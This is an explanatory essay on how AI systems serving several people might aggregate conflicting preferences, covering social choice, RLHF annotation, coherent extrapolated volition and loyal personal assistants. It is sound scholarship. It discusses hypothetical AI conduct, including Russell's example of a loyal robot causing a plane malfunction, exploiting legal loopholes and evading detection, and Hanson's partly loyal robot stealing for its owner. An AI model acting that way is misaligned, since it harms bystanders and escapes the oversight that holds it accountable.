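# Respecting Each Person's Preferences When People Disagree: Individual Treatment and Aggregation in AI Systems

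## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI system built to satisfy human preferences uses evidence of what someone wants, such as choices, instructions or ratings, to select the action that best fits those preferences. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, developed most of this approach for one person and one machine. But many systems affect several people, who often want incompatible things. A designer can treat the group as one client or treat each person individually, but a designer who treats people individually still has to combine their different preferences to choose one action. Economists and philosophers have studied how to do this for more than two hundred years, in the field now called social choice theory.

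In a small example, Ana, Ben and Chloe share a home managed by one AI system, which has to adopt one of three house rules. The numbers measure how strongly each person favours each rule.

| | Parties at any hour (P) | Quiet after eleven (Q) | Quiet all day (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose the system has a preference-satisfaction procedure that never makes a mistake. The procedure takes evidence of what a person wants and returns the action that best satisfies that person's preferences. It returns P for Ana and Ben, and R for Chloe. All three answers are correct, but the home can have only one rule. More evidence about what each person wants would not help, because the procedure is already right about all three.

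### How the question arises in AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for AI in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. They are that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, that it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and that its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell and colleagues formalise these principles in the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a robot must bring about a good outcome but only the human knows what counts as one. The robot begins with a probability distribution over what the human might want and updates it as the two interact.

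A robot assisting one human shares that person's goal, but three humans may have no single goal for it to share, and the first principle does not specify how to combine "human preferences" when they clash. Russell lists as an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extend the model to a robot with any number of principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. They note that no machine can perfectly match the preferences of all its principals when those preferences differ. Ana, Ben and Chloe are principals of the home system. A neighbour kept awake by the parties is a bystander, because the system affects the neighbour but does not act on the neighbour's behalf.

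Chat assistants raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hired annotators compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict which outputs people will prefer, and developers then train the assistant to produce outputs that score well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers designed RLHF for one person's feedback, but developers almost always apply it to judgments from many people.

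### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a comparison made from someone's point of view. "Chloe prefers R to P" can therefore be true whichever house rule is best. Philosophers disagree about how much the comparison takes into account. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the view that preferences in economics are total evaluations, which take everything into account. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) opposes that view and argues that economics can manage without such an explicit definition.

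A utility function represents one person's preferences by giving higher numbers to the options that person prefers. If only the ranking matters, Ana's 10, 6 and 0 could be replaced by 3, 2 and 1. If the numbers must also show how strongly she prefers each option, the usual way to measure them is with gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. Ana's 6 for Q means that she likes Q exactly as much as a lottery with a 60% chance of P and a 40% chance of R. Chloe's 5 for Q means that she likes it exactly as much as a coin toss between R and P.

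Gambles fix the distances on each person's own scale, but they do not show that Chloe's 10 is as strong a preference as Ana's 10. That is an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss, and it needs a separate argument. For now, the three scales in the example are assumed to match.

The numbers in the table record welfare preferences, which concern only how well one's own life goes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish these from all-things-considered preferences, which also include moral and social considerations. Ana gains most from late parties, but she might still prefer Q all things considered after learning that Chloe works early shifts. If the system then treated that preference as a measure of Ana's own enjoyment, it would count Chloe's sleep twice, once for Ana and once for Chloe.

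The judgments collected in AI training are often neither kind. An annotator who hates parties can still mark one reply about party planning as more helpful than another, because the task is to apply a standard of helpfulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. They illustrate the problem with mixing the kinds through a hypothetical case in which most users say they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers may measure enjoyment quite well, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should build the model once the interests of copyright holders are considered.

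### Aggregation and the Pareto principle

An aggregation rule is a function that takes many people's preferences and returns one collective ranking or choice. If Ana, Ben and Chloe must each vote for P or Q, there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of votes. A rule assigns each pattern one of three results (P, Q or a tie), so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules even for this small case, using the counting method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. These include majority rule and a rule that always follows Ana's vote.

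The Pareto principle, or unanimity, removes some of these rules. Its weak form requires the collective ranking to place one option above another whenever every person strictly prefers it. For the vote between P and Q, this fixes the result for two of the eight patterns and leaves 3⁶ = 729 rules, including Ana's dictatorship.

The principle doesn't settle anything in the shared home, because Chloe's ranking is the exact reverse of Ana's and Ben's, so all three never prefer the same option in any pair. It would apply if someone proposed a fourth rule, quiet after eleven with the heating off, which all three like less than Q. The principle demands little, but it is important in theory because it is a premise of Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from it and assumptions about rational choice under risk.

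### Three designs for the shared home

Person-by-person treatment means running the procedure once for each individual, without first merging people into a group. Its two versions differ in what happens to the individual results.

Under separate service, each person has a loyal assistant that acts for that person alone. Ana's and Ben's assistants press for P and Chloe's presses for R. This arrangement is enough for many household decisions, such as what to play through headphones, because each assistant can satisfy its own principal without affecting anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that little is lost when each party runs its own AI system, provided the systems impose few burdens on others. Noise at two in the morning does burden others, so the three assistants would have to negotiate, and the result would depend on what happens if they fail to agree. If the existing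 lease permits parties, for example, Chloe's assistant starts from a weak position.

Separate modelling keeps one system, which works out each person's preferences individually and then applies a rule to combine them. If the rule adds the utilities, P scores 20, Q scores 17 and R scores 10, so the home gets parties at any hour. If the rule scores each option by whoever does worst under it, P and R each score 0 and Q scores 5, so the home gets quiet after eleven. Both calculations start from the same perfect models of the same three people. Another possible rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the common approaches, treats every conflict between individuals as a tie. In this home, it would leave all three options tied and choose none of them.

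Joint treatment applies the procedure to the group as a whole and produces no separate result for each member. Fickinger and colleagues describe systems of both these last types, and the difference comes down to the order of operations. Write *E*₁ to *E*ₙ for the evidence about each person, "infer" for the step that turns evidence into a utility function, *W* for the combining rule, and "choose" for the step that finds the best action:

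- Separate modelling: choose( *W*( infer(*E*₁), …, infer(*E*ₙ) ) )
- Joint treatment: choose( infer(*E*₁, …, *E*ₙ) )

Joint treatment can still favour some people over others, even though the second line contains no *W*. Suppose the home system keeps a log in which Chloe has asked for quiet ten times and Ana and Ben have each asked once for a late party. Ten of the twelve pooled requests favour quiet, so a procedure that fits a single preference to the log will infer that its client likes quiet. Under separate modelling, Chloe's ten requests would only reduce the system's uncertainty about Chloe. A designer could balance the log by taking one answer from each person on each pair of options. The pooled client would then lean towards P over Q and Q over R, each by two answers to one, but the evidence that Chloe minds a great deal would be lost.

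However, joint treatment does not have to use raw logs. The three could hold a house meeting, agree on Q, and give the system that decision as its instruction. In that case the group does act as one client, and any unfairness comes from how the meeting went.

### Conflict, mistaken belief and noise

Some disagreements come from differing beliefs rather than conflicting preferences. Suppose Chloe wanted R only because she believed that the landlord would evict the household after a single complaint. Reading the lease might end the dispute without anyone giving anything up. Mistaken beliefs can also hide a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. This spurious agreement is the standard case in which even the Pareto principle looks doubtful.

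The distinction matters for voting because a majority can be more reliable than its members on a question of fact. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Under the same assumptions, Condorcet's jury theorem shows that this probability approaches 100% as the group grows. The theorem does not support letting Ana and Ben outvote Chloe about parties, because their wish for parties is a preference, not an estimate of a fact that Chloe has got wrong.

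*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, they extend the designers' own views to new cases, so designers can treat disagreement as error. In the second, they supply evidence. If the evidence concerns an objective fact, taking the majority answer may be defensible, but if it concerns what a community thinks, the spread of opinion is itself the finding. In the third, annotators have the authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public, and how to combine their votes is a question of fairness. The same 60–40 split can therefore be an error rate in one project and a division of public opinion in another, but developers seldom state which role they have in mind.

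Some recorded disagreement does not reflect settled views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in which an annotator had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such inconsistency is a warning sign, but consistent ratings do not prove that annotators interpret the question in the same way. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and someone who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will disagree reliably about a question they understand differently.

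Removing the inconsistent annotators can also skew the results. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the less consistent annotators also tended to rate content as less harmful. Part of that link may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary, but removing these annotators still gives less weight to the view that the content is less harmful.

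Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous either/or answers cannot separate these possibilities. Imagine an even split between two options. Three quite different populations could produce it:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a side at random each time | Half the time | Half the time | Never |
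| Two fixed camps of equal size | Half the time | Never | Never |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form demands one | Half the time | Half the time | Always |

Anonymous data can show only the first column, which is the same in every row. Asking the same people again identifies the fixed camps, and letting people abstain identifies those with no preference, so both are needed to tell all three populations apart. Saravanan and colleagues tested the result only on synthetic data, so it establishes what cannot be learned from anonymous answers but leaves open how common each population is. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) offers a further clue, finding that re-reading was associated with agreement between annotators, and long, looping paths through the text with disagreement.

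The cases also call for different remedies. Random answers call for averaging, fixed camps call for personalisation or an explicit rule for settling conflicts, and missing preferences call for asking a better question or postponing the decision. If a home system counted button presses without recording who pressed them, its data would not show which remedy its residents needed.

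## Whether one person's preferences can be worked out alone

Separate modelling assumes that the home system could identify what Ana wants without knowing anything about Ben or Chloe. This assumption can fail if Ana cares how Ben's life goes, because what satisfies her then depends partly on what satisfies him. It can also fail if other people have shaped what she wants, because she would want something different if she had lived among different people.

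### What a person would want with more knowledge

Even one person's observed choices can be a poor guide to their preferences. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means using a model of their mind to work out such choices.

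The economist John Harsanyi made a similar distinction between manifest and true preferences in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. Manifest preferences are those shown in a person's behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. Harsanyi thought only true preferences should count towards social utility, but he insisted that a person's own preferences must still be the final test of what is good for them.

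Yudkowsky applied the idea to all of humanity. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by acting on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together", wherever these wishes agree. CEV could later be replaced with a different system or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes favored that.

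The condition about being the people we wish we were goes beyond correcting factual mistakes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. A full model of Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

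Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, for example if Fred could develop in several directions. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. The diamond case involves very little distance, since Fred would agree as soon as he saw inside the boxes. Yudkowsky thought people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily accept, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone else's own good.

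### Growing up alone and growing up together

The clause about growing up together means that an AI should not give a simulated person more knowledge and more time to think in complete isolation. Yudkowsky writes that the model should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People predictably influence one another, so a model without those influences would be less accurate. Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people kinder.

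The choice could change the result in the shared home. In isolation, an extrapolated Ana learns how noise affects sleep, thinks it over and may still like late parties best. If the model includes several more years of living with Chloe, Ana may stop enjoying parties that keep Chloe awake and come to prefer quiet after eleven. The system would still produce a separate result for each person, but it would need evidence about all three to produce any of them. The formula for separate modelling would become:

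choose( *W*( infer₁(*E*₁, …, *E*ₙ), …, inferₙ(*E*₁, …, *E*ₙ) ) )

The number on "infer" shows whose preferences the step returns.

But living together can also wear people down. Chloe might stop objecting to parties because nobody ever listened to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and that the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. A designer who simulates the three together therefore has to decide whether Ana becoming more considerate and Chloe becoming resigned both count as growing up. Yudkowsky answers that people's own extrapolated wishes should determine which influences count. But those wishes depend on earlier influences, and he accepts that the programmers have to choose where the process starts.

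Extrapolating each person alone doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the real Ana has already grown up among other people. It only stops their influence at the moment the system measures her. Arbital nevertheless leaves out the clause about growing up together. It lists three directions for extrapolating an individual: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with some more self-control. Considering more arguments would expose Ana to Chloe's reasons but not reproduce the affection or embarrassment that might come from living with her.

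Yudkowsky also rejected a simpler plan, in which the AI starts by giving each person whatever their own extrapolated volition favours. His main reason was that this choice would be hard to reverse. A collective process could later decide to hand power to individuals, but individuals with separate volitions would have no way to rewrite the rules for how their wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

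Infants are Yudkowsky's hardest case for individual extrapolation. A six-month-old baby has no plan to become an adult human, and the expectation that it will comes from its genes and its parents. Extrapolating the baby's mind alone might therefore produce a strange, very capable infant instead of a grown person. Most people would probably think this a terrible thing to do to a child, but their objection does not come from the child's present preferences. Yudkowsky shared the objection, but he did not think the moral answer was obvious and allowed that a later civilisation might let the infant go its own way.

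### Where the extrapolated wishes disagree

CEV doesn't guarantee that people would end up wanting the same things. In the original proposal, the AI's influence depends on how many people share a wish, how strongly they hold it, how settled it is and how much opposition it meets. Unlike in majority voting, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

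The proposal also requires more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Yudkowsky wrote that if humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If there is too much spread and muddle to extrapolate at all, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. He changed his mind about part of this within two days. He worried that a rule requiring compromise would be almost impossible to remove if removing it also required compromise, so he no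 longer wanted the rules about agreement to bind the starting procedure in every case.

Arbital distinguishes disagreement on some questions from disagreement on everything. Nearly everyone might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent that outcome and leave the toppings alone. If extrapolating people's preferences showed no agreement even about the paperclips, the AI's designers should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly.

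Leaving the toppings alone works because people can order their own pizzas, but the home has only one rule about noise. If Ana, Ben and Chloe still disagree after extrapolation, an AI that does nothing leaves the existing lease in force, which favours whoever likes the lease. For choices that people must share, Arbital suggests that if two people want juice and the AI can bring only one kind, it should look for a safe kind that both would like. Failing that, it should flip a coin to decide whose taste to favour, then find a kind which that person likes and the other doesn't much mind.

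That is already an aggregation rule. Weighing the strong wishes of 10% against the weak wishes of 60% is another, and it also requires comparing how strongly different people want things. Extrapolation might leave fewer conflicts, but a designer still has to choose how to settle them.

### When one person's satisfaction depends on another's

Extrapolation changes people's preferences but does not make them independent of one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise AI alignment researchers for often assuming that preferences are "asocial", or concerned only with what is best for the person who holds them. That assumption allows for some social influence, such as when someone follows a custom because it is convenient. But a parent's concern for a child and a feminist's wish to uphold a norm of equality are social in content. A model of the parent's preferences would therefore be inaccurate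 if it ignored the child.

One reply is to include the child in the parent's utility function. Recursive utility functions do this by giving weight to other people's utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben are close friends. Write x_A and x_B for how well each one's own life goes, and U_A and U_B for their total utilities, including their concern for each other:

- U_A = x_A + 0.5 U_B
- U_B = x_B + 0.5 U_A

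Each definition refers to the other, but the two equations have a solution. If x_A = 6 and x_B = 3, substituting the second equation into the first gives U_A = 6 + 0.5(3 + 0.5 U_A), or U_A = 7.5 + 0.25 U_A. So U_A = 10, and U_B = 3 + 5 = 8. A system can give Ana and Ben separate utility functions and still represent their friendship, but it has to solve for both utilities at once.

Adding up these utilities has the awkward effect of giving more weight to people whom others care about. If Ana's own life improves by one unit, Ben gains half a unit because he cares about her, she gains another quarter because she cares about him, and so on. The series 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 2, of which 4/3 goes to Ana and 2/3 to Ben. If nobody cares about Chloe and she cares about nobody, U_C = x_C, so a unit for Chloe adds only 1. A system that maximised the total would help Ana rather than Chloe unless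 Chloe stood to gain more than twice as much.

The method also works only if there are limits on how much people care about each other. If Ana and Ben each gave the other's utility a weight of 1, the equations would have no solution for these numbers. With weights of 2, they would give U_A = −4 and U_B = −5, and improving either person's life would lower both utilities. For two people, the equations give sensible results as long as the product of the two weights is less than 1. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when larger systems of this kind give each person a unique utility function over the ways of dividing goods. He showed that well-behaved systems fit the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, in which, roughly, each person's own term outweighs the terms for everyone else.

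Recursive functions can thus account for people caring about one another, but they are less help in explaining how people came to care. Ben's weight of 0.5 might reflect friendship or years of being told to put Ana first, and the equations would be the same in both cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the approach still treats preferences as basic, when it may be necessary to examine the values and norms behind them.

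The weight may not be stable either. According to the encyclopedia article *Preferences, Interdependent*, people's concern for others varies with how they perceive a decision, including how deserving and how socially distant the others seem. Ben might care a great deal about Ana when she is ill and very little when she is playing loud music. The article suggests that adding more terms to the utility function probably would not solve this, and recommends studying how people perceive decisions.

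### Which preferences about other people should count

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to the kind of advantage Ana has over Chloe. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) explains that he distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school may have a personal preference for segregation because it improves his own chances, or an external preference for it because he despises black people. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences makes people's success depend on how much respect or affection others have for them. He called this double counting and proposed counting only personal preferences. Under this proposal, the system in the example would add up x_A, x_B and x_C, and a unit for Chloe would count as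 much as a unit for Ana.

H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is undercounting, because it fails to give equal weight to the people who hold them. Ben's concern for Ana, for example, is a real preference of his. Dworkin later said he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself. Chang agrees that the phrase assumes what it needs to prove, but defends a version of the exclusion on other grounds. Chang argues that if the point of adding up preferences is to treat everyone's interests impartially, counting partial preferences would bring back favouritism.

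Harsanyi originally proposed a narrower filter. He would exclude "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even when they are someone's true preferences. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice. Yudkowsky excludes Fred's hatred because Fred himself would reject it, but Harsanyi's filter would also exclude the sadism of someone who had thought carefully about it and still approved of it. Chang records that Harsanyi moved to Dworkin's position in 1988 and excluded all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

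The wider exclusion covers parents' concern for their children. If the system counted that concern, a child with two devoted parents would have a stronger claim to scarce medicine than an equally sick orphan. Excluding it gives the two children equal claims. But a parent whose child dies may lose sleep, health and all pleasure in life, and it would be odd not to count those as the parent's own losses. Chang notes that Dworkin never specifies what counts as a "good". On a broad enough definition, any external preference could be redescribed as a personal one.

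Envy and sadism are reasons to have some filter. If Ben envies Ana, his equation might be U_B = x_B − 0.5 U_A. If Ana does not care about Ben, a unit for her then adds only half a unit to the total. If the weight is −1.5, as it might be for a sadist, taking a unit away from Ana raises the total by half a unit. R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by saying that real sadists never have desires strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that the desires need not be so strong if enough people share them. For the same reason, merely discounting such desires would not be enough.

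A negative weight does not show why someone wants another person to do worse. An employee who resents a colleague's higher pay may be envious, or may have noticed that the employer is treating people unfairly. Amartya Sen, whom Chang discusses, compares two situations in which one person gains at another's expense and each person's utility is the same in both. In the first, the government has moved wealth from a richer person to a poorer one. In the second, it has let the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. To treat these cases differently, a filter needs information about motives, which utilities alone do not contain.

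Moral convictions are a problem for Dworkin's broad exclusion because they affect how people live as well as what they want for others. He would exclude an ascetic's preference to consume little so that others can have more. Chang observes that a planner following that rule would see the ascetic's sacrifice as a distortion and have a reason to correct it by encouraging the ascetic to consume more. The planner would also have a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling out of conviction.

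Chang's modified rule counts moral and altruistic preferences when they concern the holder's own life, but not when they concern how others should live. An ascetic can live without comforts, and a parent can spend everything on their child. But the system would not treat either preference as a reason to make other people do the same, or the parent's preference as a reason to put that child ahead of someone else's.

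To apply any of these rules, someone must decide which preferences to filter out. Harsanyi hoped for a theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests, but conceded that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had proposed the distinction, gave no clear criterion for it. Robert Goodin, another philosopher Chang draws on, suggested deriving the filter from the reasons for adding up preferences in the first place. Dworkin and Hart could still disagree under that approach about what equal treatment means.

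Yudkowsky did not want programmers to make the decision, because someone who tells an AI to extrapolate compassion and ignore hatred has already judged that compassion is good and hatred bad. He proposed extrapolating people's capacity to make that judgment instead. He declined to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure for the same reason, expecting that he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. As a result, the starting procedure would contain no protection against a majority whose extrapolated wishes were cruel.

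Arbital adds a filter as a fallback. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's volition, and the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors would then accept or reject the result. After a rejection, the AI would repeat the process, leaving out any part of a person that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power. A second rejection would shut the system down. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky also warns that some bargaining rules would give great power to people who want to harm others.

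The fallback would clearly remove a sadist's wish to hurt people. It might also remove part of a parent's devotion, if the parent would use unlimited power to help one child however much that harmed other people's children. The project's contributors would then decide whether to run the result.

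## A separate, loyal assistant for each person

When each person has their own loyal assistant, no one has to approve a single result for everyone. The case for this design rests on people's knowledge of their own aims, the difficulty of ranking one person's wishes against another's, and the ability of existing institutions to handle disputes.

### The case for separate service

People usually know their own aims better than any central authority does. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can have individuals' detailed local knowledge. In Krier's examples, a personal assistant could learn preferences too detailed for a city's noise or traffic rules, such as that its owner tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share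 a car if the detour added less than ten minutes.

The assistant still has to get this knowledge from its owner. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that owners may be unable to state their preferences fully, and assistants may misread the ones they do state. They expect these problems to be worse when people care about more things at once. Someone selling a home mostly weighs price against speed, while a buyer may care about the commute, schools, safety, layout and resale value. An assistant that serves its owner well when selling a home could therefore serve them badly when buying one.

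Giving each person a separate assistant also means that no central body has to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. A single system choosing a rule for the shared home has to decide whether Ana's and Ben's gains from late parties outweigh Chloe's loss of sleep, whereas Chloe's own assistant only has to consider how much each outcome matters to Chloe. Russell makes the same point about "loyal AI" in *Human Compatible*. If Harriet owns the robot Robbie and Robbie attends only to Harriet's preferences, Robbie never faces a trade-off between people. But when the assistants can't agree, the lease and the local noise law apply, and the people who wrote them have usually already had to weigh sleep against fun.

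Negotiation, markets and law then have to deal with the conflicts that remain. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could make a private deal without regulation. People seldom do, because finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them costs too much. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. Obadia (2026), in a research programme thesis for the British funding agency ARIA, argues that AI is drastically reducing these costs and imagines AI agents as people's "faithful representatives".

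All of this assumes that the assistant is loyal to its owner, but the company that built it may have other interests. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) give the example of Amazon's shopping assistant, which does not tell users how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. They propose a legal duty of loyalty to users, beginning in areas such as health and finance. The duty would fall on developers and on the companies that deploy the assistants, because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense. These proposals would protect Chloe from the company behind her assistant, but not from Ana's assistant.

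### Russell's objection to a machine loyal only to its owner

Russell imagines that Harriet has promised to attend her anniversary dinner but has a meeting with the secretary-general at the same time. Robbie causes a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cared about other people, Robbie would reject this plan because it would go against her preferences. If she were indifferent to them, Robbie would have no reason not to interfere with planes or other people's bank accounts. A sadistic Harriet would be worse still, since Robbie would look for ways to hurt people for her pleasure.

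Russell argues that the law would not be enough to restrain a loyal assistant. Some people have proposed strict liability, which would make Harriet or the manufacturer pay for any harm Robbie caused, much as a dog's owner pays when the dog bites a child. Russell answers that a sufficiently capable Robbie would avoid detection. Much bad behaviour is also legal. Robbie could push into supermarket queues, or walk past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Russell thinks such conduct would "become intolerable when carried out on a large scale", and that legislators could pass hundreds of new laws a day without closing all the loopholes. Humans don't exploit most loopholes because they understand the moral principles behind the law or lack the ingenuity to find the gaps, but a loyal and very capable machine might have neither restraint.

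The economist Robin Hanson disagrees in *Russell's Human Compatible*, his review of the book. He thinks Russell pictures a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the other robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, so clever robot servants would cause no more cheating than clever human servants do. This is a good answer for visible offences such as queue-jumping, and equally capable robots might also detect much of the theft. But monitoring takes effort and benefits even owners whose robots do none of it, so a robot loyal only to its owner would have a reason to leave it to others. Human servants also have consciences, a restraint that Russell expects loyal machines to lack.

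Russell does not recommend perfect impartiality either. In another of his examples, Harriet comes home hungry and asks an impartial Robbie for dinner, but Robbie is leaving for Somalia, where people need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would benefit from it. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some special loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to the price she paid, and that society might have to compensate her when Robbie helps others. But linking loyalty to price would give richer owners more loyal robots.

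Hanson objects that giving Harriet any extra weight could lead Robbie to steal for her. For example, suppose Robbie counts a stranger's loss at 90% of an equal loss to Harriet, and £100 is worth the same to both. Robbie would then count taking £100 from the stranger and giving it to Harriet as a net gain of 100 − 90 = 10. A partly loyal machine therefore needs firm rules against theft as well as some concern for strangers.

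### Good service to each person can be bad for everyone

An assistant can also make things worse without breaking any law or having a callous owner. Suppose Ana and Ben share a kitchen, and each has an assistant that books evenings in it. An assistant that shows restraint books only the evenings its owner expects to cook. One that applies pressure books every free evening, in case its owner wants it. The table gives illustrative values for each result, with Ana's first.

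| | Ben's assistant shows restraint | Ben's assistant applies pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ana's assistant applies pressure | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben's assistant shows restraint, Ana gets 4 if her assistant applies pressure and 3 if it shows restraint. If Ben's assistant applies pressure, she gets 1 if hers does too and 0 if it shows restraint. Her assistant therefore serves her better by applying pressure whatever Ben's does, and the same is true for Ben. Each ends up with 1, although both could have had 3 if both assistants had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A more accurate model of Ana's preferences would not help, because her assistant has already chosen what is best for her given what Ben's assistant does.

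Moderate concern for the other person would change the result. If Ana's assistant gives Ben's payoff a weight of *w*, restraint beats pressure when 3 + 3*w* > 4 if Ben's assistant shows restraint, and when 4*w* > 1 + *w* if it applies pressure. Both conditions reduce to *w* > 1/3. Repetition can have the same effect without any such concern, if each assistant shows restraint until the other applies pressure and then applies pressure in every later round. Breaking the truce gains 1 point now and loses 2 in each later round, so it brings no net gain as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. That is more likely for Ana and Ben, who meet in the kitchen every day, than for two strangers whose assistants want the same restaurant table and who may never deal with each other again.

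Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, call situations of this kind collective action problems and expect assistants that serve only their users to make some of them worse. Ticket-buying software already lets resellers buy up seats and undermine fair prices. Social norms and concern for reputation usually restrain people, but an assistant may pursue its user's interests without either restraint. Where the law is clear, developers can build in a rule, such as paying for goods in a shop. A regulator or an agreement among developers would have to penalise violations, because otherwise a company could win customers by selling an assistant that broke the rule. Other cases have no settled rule. Gabriel and colleagues ask whether someone should buy a ticket for a neighbourhood fireworks show that they can see well from the street.

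The harm can also be too small for anyone to notice in a single case. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount, but who together cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own.

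Loyal assistants could produce a milder version in a building with 1,000 residents. Suppose each assistant can benefit its owner by 1 unit through an action that harms each of the other 999 residents by 0.002 units, such as running an appliance at the busiest hour. If all of them do it, each resident gains 1 unit and loses 999 × 0.002 = 1.998, a net loss of 0.998. A rule that let assistants ignore effects too small to notice would permit every one of these actions. To avoid the loss, an assistant would have to add up its effects on all the neighbours, including those it has never dealt with.

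### An experiment with bystanders

Even a single assistant may hurt someone who doesn't have one. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of simulations for studying this. Each simulation takes place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and bystander each try to reach a goal, earn a point when they arrive, and then receive a new goal elsewhere. An AI assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and its training ignores the bystander's interests.

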